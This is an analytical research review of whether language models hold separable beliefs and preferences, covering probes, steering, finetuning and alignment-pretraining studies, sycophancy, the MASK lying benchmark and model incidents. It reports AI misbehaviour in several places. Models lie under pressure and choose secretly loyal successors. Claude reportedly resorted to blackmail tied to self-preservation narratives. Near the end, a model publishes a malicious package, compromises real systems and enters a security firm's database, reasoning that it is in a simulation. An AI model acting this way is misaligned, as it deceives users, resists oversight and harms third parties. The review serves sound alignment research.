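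The predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and remained accurate for topics that the researchers left out of the training. When they told a model that it adored cheese, both the score for tasks about cheese and the model's tendency to choose them rose.

In Gemma, the researchers could also control which task the model chose by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Varying the strength moved the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen. The direction therefore meets something like the use criterion in Gemma, but the evidence in Qwen is only a correlation.

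Scores along this direction depend on the character the model is playing. In Gemma, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones under an ordinary assistant persona, but lower under an evil one. The order did not reverse when Gilg and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate model that only encodes text. This suggests that the direction in Gemma reflects how the current character values a task and not just what the text describes.

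In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that is harder to classify. In the conversations they used, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They averaged the model's activations after a paragraph had satisfied the rule and subtracted the average from before. This direction seems to track whether the model's current approach is likely to work.

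When the researchers steered Qwen towards the high end of this direction while it solved mathematics problems, it backtracked less often and was more likely to say that its answer would be correct. This looks like a credence in its own success. But training a preference also changed scores on the direction. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick one favoured word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The favoured word had the highest score in 21% of lists before the training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2% afterwards.

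The effect spread to unrelated work. When the researchers told a copy to use its favoured word to name things in a program, it wrote fewer code comments, as it did when they steered it towards confidence. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's confidence in its own course of action, because raising the direction on a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose that word. In Gemma, raising the preference direction on a task did make the model choose that task. A model may therefore have separate directions for favouring an option and for expecting to succeed, but these two results come from different models.

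### Are "good" and "true" one direction?

The strongest evidence against a clean separation comes from Lu, Song and Wang's *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers.

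Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this direction on other tasks. This changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b", positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with positions along a direction found from true and false statements. They conclude that one axis represents both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true. They found similar axes in seven other models.

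Steering affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When the researchers steered the model towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, its stated reason was that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

The correlation of 0.995 is less decisive than it looks. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, positions along any two directions that separate the clusters will be almost perfectly correlated, even if the directions are quite different. The tasks also share something besides goodness and truth, because the model has to accept or reject something in each. The direction was taken from the last token before the answer, where we would expect to find the model's decision to say "support", "right" or "yes".

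The axis may therefore represent assent, meaning readiness to endorse a statement, which both beliefs and preferences can produce. For example, a juror may vote "guilty" because she believes the defendant did it or because she wants to go home. In some cases, the steered model reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning, which suggests that it still had the right information. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis will have little influence on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, where there is no statement to accept or reject.

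We could test that prediction by steering the cake model to agree that cakes bake at 450°F, then asking it for oven code without mentioning the claim. If the code still uses 350°F, the steering changed what the model endorses but not what it believes. If the code changes too, the case for a single state is much stronger.

The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found also separates true statements from false ones. In Gemma, the average scores for the two differed by about 1.9 standard deviations, although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks. Belief and preference could still be distinct. In one version of the test, the researchers asked the model to say the statement. An assistant trained to be accurate should prefer to say true things, so its preference would depend on what it believes.

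When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to about −1.84. We would expect this if the character still distinguished true from false but now preferred to say what is false. But a probe on the separate text encoder also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie, so the prompt's wording may account for part of the result.

### Reading and steering them separately

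The liar experiment needs a truth probe running in the same model as the preference probe. If belief and preference are separate, the truth probe should keep scoring "cakes bake at 350°F" as true while the preference probe's score for saying it falls. Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth scores change little when a model plays a role, and Gilg and colleagues found that preference scores can reverse. But the two studies used different models and different characters, and a historical figure who sincerely holds false beliefs differs from a character who lies.

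Reading two different scores wouldn't be enough, because one of them might play no part in what the model does. Researchers would also have to steer each direction and check that the other stayed where it was. For the cake model, we would expect the following results if the two are separate:

| What we steer | Spoken answer about cakes | Temperature in oven code | Answer when trying to mislead a rival |
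|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from 350°F to 450°F | Changes to 450°F | Changes to 450°F | Changes to something other than 450°F |
| Preference for saying "450°F" | Changes to 450°F | Stays at 350°F | May be 450°F |

We know of no study showing that truth and preference can be both read and steered separately in one model. The nearest result is from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it. This counts against a besire, a single state that both represents the harm and produces the refusal. But harmfulness is partly a value judgement, so the result doesn't show whether a plain factual belief, such as one about oven temperatures, is separate from a preference for stating it.

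The experiment would also have to account for preferences that depend on beliefs. If we steer the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, an honest assistant should start to prefer saying so. Its preference score for that sentence should then rise, but this wouldn't show that the two directions are the same. It would be more informative to raise the preference for saying "450°F" and check whether the truth score also rises. If it does, the model may be coming to believe what it prefers to say, or the truth probe may have been measuring approval. The oven code would help us decide which.

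## Does training on facts change preferences, and training on preferences change beliefs?

Training offers a rougher version of the steering experiment. If beliefs and preferences are separate, researchers should be able to train one and leave the other as it was. For the cake model, there are four possible effects:

| | Possible effect on belief | Possible effect on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Training on documents that say cakes bake at 450°F | The model's oven code uses 450°F | The model favours very hot ovens, even for food it knows they will ruin |
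| Training that rewards the answer "450°F" | The model's oven code uses 450°F | The model says "450°F" to anyone who asks, whatever its oven code uses |

Earlier experiments cover two of the four cases. SDF changed the premises models used in new tasks, and the copies of Qwen that Jiang and colleagues trained to pick "grapefruit" came to favour that word. The other two cases are crossovers, in which training aimed at one state changes the other.

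A new belief can change someone's choices without changing her preferences. Someone who learns how battery hens live may stop buying eggs because she already cared about animals. To show that training on facts has changed a model's preferences, we need a change in behaviour that the new belief doesn't explain. Kumar and colleagues may have found one in their trust game. Two copies of a model expected similar returns from a generous user, but the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent much less money.

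### Documents about the world

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compares two kinds of training. In one, models learned from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment shifted on questions directly about those topics, but not on loosely related questions, and their behaviour on practical tasks didn't change. In the other, models learned from conversations that stated liberal or conservative views. The effect weakened on questions further from the training topics, but it also appeared in a practical task that measured gender bias. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to action more readily than beliefs taught as facts.

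We would expect this if training on facts changed only beliefs. But the models could also have learned the documents without believing them, or believed them and had no reason to act differently. An assistant that thinks factory farming is cruel may still write the chicken recipe a user asked for, because it gives more weight to what the user wants.

The comparison is also confounded, because the two kinds of training used different topics and formats. Format can matter a good deal. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations planted false facts as well as documents did when they trained the model on both sides of the conversation, but less well when they trained it only on the assistant's replies. A cleaner experiment would present the same topics in both formats. Even then, political statements would be hard to classify. "Rent control hurts tenants" is a factual claim that also signals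 a political preference, so training on it could change the model's beliefs or its preferences.

### Documents about AI systems

Training on documents about how AI systems behave has produced much larger effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the descriptions of AI in the training text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

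The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents in which AIs behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. Adding documents in which AIs behave badly raised it to 51%. The researchers had written thousands of documents about scenarios like the one in each question, so the models might have been recalling the approved choice. But on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the good examples reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. The benefit persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

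In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result with a larger model. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, using either good or bad examples. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the original study.

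The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. When the models worked as agents, the two copies' average scores weren't significantly different from each other or from those of a copy that had skipped the documents. In conversations, the two copies scored similarly on all but two tests, and on one of those the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. Both did at least as well in conversations as the copy that had skipped the documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment made the subject more salient, whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. If so, the documents can't have worked by changing a belief about how AIs behave, because a model that had learned that AIs deceive people should act differently from one that had learned that they don't.

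The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, mostly early in training, while OpenAI used about 340 million, all of them after pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning training may also have shaped its models' behavior more than any documents they were trained on.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles the one on factory farming. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that presented compassion towards animals as something helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers. The model trained on documents also became more compassionate towards people.

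Describing AI systems may therefore work better than describing farms. But the model trained on documents had 5.12 million relevant tokens in its training data, while the other model had only 0.19 million. The language model that wrote the documents also graded the answers, so it may have graded answers more highly when they resembled its own writing. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, which suggests that the documents' effect was not very stable.

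### Believing that you want something

"AI assistants want to be honest" is a claim about the world that describes a preference. People can usually believe such a claim without acquiring the preference. An accountant who learns that most accountants like golf doesn't start to like golf. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because it writes an assistant's replies partly by predicting what an assistant would say. If it learns that assistants refuse to deceive people, it becomes more likely to write a refusal when asked to deceive someone, so a belief about assistants can affect its replies as a preference would.

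It is as if Anscombe's shopper had lost his own list and finished his shopping using the detective's list of his purchases. If the detective had written "margarine", the shopper would buy margarine and so make the entry true. The detective's list is supposed to match the basket, but it also determines what goes into the basket.

Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so the fall from 45% to 9% could come entirely from a more favourable prediction. The difference between a changed prediction and a changed preference may not matter to a user as long as the model keeps acting on the prediction. It would matter if the model later learned that AI systems often behave badly, because that should change the prediction but need not change a preference for behaving well.

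One alignment proposal would use this connection by training a model to believe that it dislikes lying, in the hope that it would come to dislike lying. Something similar can happen to people. We usually believe that we want something because we do want it, but a person who tells herself for long enough that she loves running may end up loving it.

An experiment in *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on a description of someone's wants isn't enough to make the model adopt them. The researchers trained models on documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed both traits 0% of the time or close to it.

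The researchers then trained the models to show only one of the two traits. A model that learned to explain science like a rubber duck also began telling users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and in none from models that weren't trained on the documents. Training on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers. Prompting the models to show the first trait also brought out the second, in 45% to 56% of answers.

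A description of a character seems to start guiding a model's behaviour once something leads the model to act as that character. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues' documents had an immediate effect. The documents described AI assistants, and the prompt had already identified the model as one.

These results support the first half of the proposal, that a model's belief about itself can change its behaviour. They don't show that the belief becomes a preference. To test that, researchers could train a model to believe that it dislikes lying, then put credible records in its context showing that it lies whenever this is convenient. If its honesty depended on the belief, it should become less honest. If it had come to prefer honesty, it should remain honest and perhaps say that it was sorry to learn about the lies. The experiment would need a control for imitation, since a model may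 copy bad behaviour it reads about, regardless of its beliefs or preferences.

### From reactions to beliefs

Researchers also test the other direction, training a model on what to say and looking for changes in what it believes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its predictions on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries.

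The researchers chose six such beliefs, in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they trained copies of ten open-weight models on about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. These reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then gave the copies a questionnaire in which each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The main analysis used only items on topics the training hadn't covered, such as why a setback happened or how to cope with it.

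Before training, the models chose a given belief's replies 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief's replies 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. General gloominess or cheerfulness doesn't explain the whole increase. When a model chose a reply of the same tone as its training, the reply matched the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three beliefs of that tone.

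Models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the "capable" one. They still had the knowledge. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, differing by at most 2.2 points. On questions that both versions could answer, the "incapable" version still chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. Models trained on the "worthless" belief were less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own.

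As a control, the researchers compared factual accuracy across all the negative and positive beliefs. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points in Llama and Gemma, but in one Qwen model it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for the negative beliefs. The training therefore left most of the models' factual knowledge intact but changed whether they used it.

Wu and colleagues explain the change by a belief about the self, but a preference could also produce it. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to a model, a wrong one costs *r*, and "I don't know" is worth 0. The model should answer if its credence *p* that it is right satisfies

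*p* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

With *r* = 1, the threshold for answering is 0.5, so a model with a credence of 0.6 should answer. If training makes it doubt its own ability and its credence falls to 0.4, it should say "I don't know". It should also say this if its credence stays at 0.6 but training makes it mind errors twice as much, which raises the threshold to 0.67. We could distinguish these two changes by asking the model for its credence and varying the stated penalty for errors, as in the experiments on medical tests. We could also show the "incapable" model a record of 50 questions that it had answered correctly, which should weaken a belief that it is incapable but need not weaken a dislike of errors.

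Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models respond to contrary evidence, which is one of the main signs of belief. Much of the shift on the questionnaire may also be a tendency to produce a certain kind of sentence whatever has happened. When they subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral prompt that didn't mention the situation, the shift in one Llama model fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The "I don't know" result is better evidence of belief, since the training included no factual questions.

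During training, a prompt told the models that they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor. The shift kept 44% to 88% of its size when the prompt instead said that the model was a helpful assistant, or when there was no such prompt. A role that the models dropped as soon as the prompt changed would not explain this.

### Training on opinions and tastes

Other narrow training has changed apparently unrelated opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers. The answers were all factually defensible, but the model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same political direction. Training on just 200 questions was enough to cause this shift, and training on musical preferences, such as a liking for country music, had similar effects.

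These shifts mostly concern values, so they aren't clearly changes in belief. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, found a change that looks more factual. They trained a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

But a model can talk like a Victorian without believing what Victorians believed. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to speak as historical figures, the models' internal representation of truth changed much less than their words. We would need similar measurements to tell whether training on the bird names changed the model's beliefs about the date or only taught it to play a character.

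Training on preferences can shift a model's stated opinions in ways that make little sense as beliefs. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Both copies' opinions moved away from the original model's in similar ways, with no consistent political direction, although the southern copy was expected to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the southern copy sometimes explained that it had meant 9, or that marriage equality is a basic human right.

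If training has changed a model's view of a policy, its other answers should fit the new view, but the copies' other answers often contradicted their ratings. Terry suggests that the copies may only have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or that training may have made them less coherent. A changed rating is therefore weak evidence that training on preferences has changed a belief.

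### Does preference training change only behaviour?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make a much more general claim. They argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches a model to act as if it believed in certain values without making it believe in them. DPO is a common alternative to RLHF that trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(*y*₊) − log π(*y*₋) − Δ])

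Here π(*y*₊) and π(*y*₋) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, Δ is the difference between their logarithms before training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of π(*y*₊) to π(*y*₋) rises above its value before training.

Their argument begins with the last step of the model's computation. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations *h* by a list of numbers for that token, *e*. The difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected token is

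*h* · (*e*₊ − *e*₋)

The quickest way to increase this difference is to push *h* in the direction *e*₊ − *e*₋. The researchers conclude that DPO works like a steering vector. In experiments with Llama 2 7B, adding such a direction to the original model improved its answers' scores on measures of alignment. Subtracting an average direction from the trained model almost restored the original model. They also found that training had changed the upper layers mostly along a single direction.

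The algebra can't show that no belief has changed, because ordinary training on text has the same property. If a document says that the capital of France is Berlin, next-token training pushes *h* towards the numbers for "Berlin" and away from those for "Paris" and other rivals. The same argument would therefore imply that training on facts can't change beliefs either.

The steering experiments have a similar problem, because a change that researchers can imitate with one vector may still be a change of belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on false facts, including the cake recipe, and finds that this training also leaves a shift in the activations. Adding that shift to a model steers it towards the training material. Also, when Wu and colleagues added a single direction to untrained models, the largest shifts were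 30% to 60% as large as those from training on reactions.

Raina and colleagues measured how often another model preferred the trained model's answers, how toxic the answers were, how closely they matched reference texts, and how truthful and helpful they were. These measures also don't test belief directly, because they don't show whether a model uses a claim as a premise in an unrelated task or gives it up when it reads good evidence against it.

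Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "believe in". Believing in honesty is at least partly favouring it, so it is closer to a preference than to a belief about the world. If direct preference optimization (DPO) gave a model a lasting preference for honest answers, it would have done what its name describes. Whether the preference is shallow enough for a small change to remove is a separate question from whether it is a belief. To test whether DPO changes beliefs, we could use it to train a model to favour "450°F" over "350°F" in conversation, then ask the model to write code for an oven and see which temperature it uses.

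### When a user disagrees

A user can change a model's answers without any training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user or tell them what they want to hear. It is usually described as a preference for approval, but a model that gives up a true claim under pressure may have stopped believing the claim.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They told a model that friends should trust each other, or that it had no real knowledge because it had learned everything from data, but gave no evidence against the claims. If the model said that it couldn't verify its own reasoning, they told it to apply the same doubt to the claim in question.

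Every model eventually stopped affirming the claims, either accepting the falsehood or suspending judgement. The eight models from October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the eight from February 2026 kept affirming the claims despite appeals to friendship, but stopped when given arguments about the limits of their knowledge. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't treat these claims as core beliefs, meaning beliefs that others depend on and that should be protected even against arguments one can't answer.

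The results show that the models can be made to concede, but not how often they do, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as conceding if it did so in any run. They also didn't test people with the same conversations. A philosophy student may admit that she can't prove she has hands and still use them to pick up her coffee. Her admission is about what she can justify, and her behaviour shows that she still believes she has hands. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that a model might similarly be accommodating the user or following an instruction, although they excluded answers that openly said so.

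Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models often treat a user's claim as evidence. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than from the user. They also adopted it more often as the stated reliability of a source increased. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

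The models' answers also moved towards the user's by about the same amount when the prompt said that the user would never see the reply. A separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see it. This makes it less likely that they were trying to please that user, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreement, which could persist without an audience.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source gave the answer, the figures were 27% and 98%, although the suggested answer was right for half of the questions. In two smaller models with billions of weights, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

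This suggests that sycophancy and learning from the context share some mechanisms. Some concessions may still not be changes of belief, since the shared weights might only help the model select an answer from the prompt. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third person. That difference could reflect a preference for agreeing with users, or a belief that users are better informed.

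### How far should a user's opinion move a model?

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compare models' answers with Bayes' rule. They ask a model for its credence in an outcome *X*, and for how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. From these answers they calculate what the model's credence in *X* should be after learning *E*. They then ask for that credence with no opinion in the prompt, with a third person predicting *X*, and with the user predicting *X*. The difference between the last two isolates the effect of the prediction coming from the user. They found this effect in several models, on tasks such as predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral. It usually made a model less consistent with Bayes' rule if the model already overreacted to evidence, but agreeing with the user could accidentally bring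 a model that underreacted closer to the right answer.

We can apply the same rule to the user's opinion itself. Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.05 that cakes bake at 450°F. It thinks a user would say so with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. After the user says so, its credence should be

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

If the model instead reports a credence of 0.8, it has moved much too far. But it may still have changed its belief, just as a gullible person believes what she is told. And a model that reports 0.07 might be making a small concession out of politeness. We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a change in the reported probability is too large, but not whether the model's credence has changed. Atwell and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the stated probabilities as behaviour and making no claim about internal states.

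To find out which has happened, we have to look beyond the concession. Suppose that a model has just agreed with a user that 2 + 2 = 5. We would expect the following:

| Observation | If its credence moved | If it is only agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how many chairs two couples need | It says five, or is unsure | It says four |
| Told that it no longer needs to agree, with no new evidence | It keeps its new answer | It goes back to four |
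| Told that someone will be hurt if the sum is wrong | It keeps its new answer or asks to check | It goes back to four |
| Truth probe applied to "2 + 2 = 4" after the concession | The score falls | The score stays high |

The first observation is the most useful because it doesn't ask the model to defend or withdraw what it said. The second and third might prompt it to work out the sum again, which would restore a belief it had briefly lost. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking about the chairs in one copy of the conversation and giving the other instructions in separate copies. They would also need to check that the probe still works in a long argument, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat format can make probes unreliable.

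## Why does the distinction matter for alignment?

If a model gives in to a user and agrees that 2 + 2 = 5, it has lied only if it still believes the answer is four. Developers also need to know why a model behaves as it does. The right repair for a model that has caused harm depends on the cause, and so does whether a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so.

### Lying and being wrong

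*The MASK Benchmark* uses a standard philosophical definition of lying. A model lies if it states something different from what it believes about the same matter and intends its audience to accept the statement as true. Whether the belief is correct is a separate question of accuracy. A model can therefore lie while giving correct information, for instance if it believes that cakes bake at 450°F and tells its user 350°F to mislead them.

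Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty only compare the model's statements with the facts. A model that knows more will score better on these tests even if it lies just as often.

MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in March 2025, is designed to measure *B* separately. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to say something false about the claim. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, which include asking the model to invent a statistic, to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or to stand by something false it said earlier.

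The researchers also ask the model about the claim three times without any pressure. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads every reply and records which answer, if any, the reply commits to, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral ones. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief, and if it avoids the question under pressure, it counts as evasive; neither case counts as a lie. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

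The researchers tested 30 models widely used in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures describe how honest models were then. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The second correlation may partly reflect how the test counts lies. In most of the examples, it can count an answer as a lie only if the model's neutral answers are consistent. A model with consistent answers to 40% of those questions can't be counted as lying on more than 40% of them, however dishonest it is. Larger models know more, so they have consistent answers to more questions and can be counted as lying on more of them.

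### What the test takes for granted

MASK assumes that a model answers sincerely when the prompt doesn't pressure it to lie. That is reasonable if that pressure is its only reason to lie. But a model that always had a reason to hide what it knew could give the same false answer with or without pressure, and MASK would count it as honest but mistaken.

The test also assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. The researchers left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, since these could reasonably change a model's mind. But the work on sycophancy suggests that models sometimes treat a user's opinion as evidence too. The test would count a model as lying even if it had come to believe the falsehood during the conversation. When the researchers later asked models whether they had lied, the models tended to admit it, so a change of belief is less likely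 to be the usual explanation.

Intent to deceive is even harder to measure. MASK doesn't measure it, but uses situations in which the output could plausibly deceive someone. If a press officer asks an assistant to write a false public statement and then issues it, the press officer is lying. The assistant is more like a ghostwriter, who can write what a client wants without asserting it. A developer may still want the assistant to refuse, but helping a user lie is a different fault from lying to the user.

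A model could pass MASK's consistency check with memorised sentences alone, but for some purposes that may not matter. If a model can retrieve the right figure but gives a false one under pressure, that is a problem whether or not the stored figure meets a stricter definition of belief.

### One bad answer, three repairs

Suppose a model tells a user that the death cap, a deadly mushroom, is safe to eat. It may be reciting a web page, it may believe the claim, or it may have learned in training to reassure people. Each cause needs a different fix, and the wrong fix can make the problem harder to detect.

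| Cause | Suitable repair | A repair that could hide the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model is reciting an error from a web page | Remove the page and its copies from the data and retrain | Reward warnings in conversation. The passage may still come out when someone asks for an article |
| It believes that death caps are edible | Correct the information, in training or in the context | Penalise the answer "safe". The model may stop saying it but still put death caps in a meal plan |
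| It knows they are deadly but favours reassuring answers | Change what training rewards | Train on more mushroom guides. The model may do better in a quiz and still reassure a worried user |

A developer who only repeated the original question might think that any of the repairs in the last column had worked. To find out whether a repair had worked, she would have to test the model in ways the repair didn't target, such as asking for the meal plan.

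After tracing a fault to training text, developers still need to know whether the text produced a memory, a belief or a preference. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, concluded that the model had resorted to blackmail because of internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. Such text could have given Claude lines to repeat, a belief about how AI systems behave, or a preference for its own survival. Removing the text might prevent all three in a new model. In an existing model, better information about AI systems might correct the belief without changing the preference.

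### Did Claude think it was in a simulation?

In 2026, Anthropic revised a diagnosis of this kind. It had been testing whether Claude could break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python software. Mythos 5 created a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that it was in a simulation.

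The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed this attack and two others mainly to a false belief about the environment. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise blamed the way companies and their partners run such tests. If that is right, developers should mostly fix the tests rather than the model, by isolating them from the internet and telling the model which systems it may attack.

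In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation and withdrew part of this explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

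Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but it rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic then edited the record of the run, adding technical details typical of a real system just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the attack, and let the model continue from there. The share of continuations in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as often as before. A belief should respond to evidence and guide action, but here the evidence changed the model's statements about the target without changing its behavior.

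Two other models responded differently to similar edits. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. The model usually said that the company was real and that it had permission. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. Its actions seem to have depended on whether it believed it had permission.

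The third was an unreleased research model that had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did if they began with a statement that the target was simulated. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether it took the target to be real, at least when its reasoning included an explicit statement either way.

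### A false belief and a bad preference together

Mythos 5 did change its behavior when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Perhaps the weaker clues had raised its credence that the target was real only slightly, since a model can write that a target "might" be real and still give this a low probability. Or perhaps it would stop only if it was nearly certain.

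We can compare these explanations with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the model's credence that its target is real, *g* the value it places on completing the exercise if the target is simulated, and *h* the cost, as the model sees it, of attacking a real target. It should go ahead only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *g* / *h*

When the researchers interrupted the run early on and asked for the probability that the targets were real, Mythos 5 said 5%. That gives odds of 1 to 19, so going ahead makes sense only if harming real people is less than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. Even at 1%, the harm would have to be less than 99 times as bad. We want a model to treat attacking strangers' computers for the sake of a test as far worse than that. So even if the model sincerely believed its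 estimates, it was probably giving too little weight to the harm.

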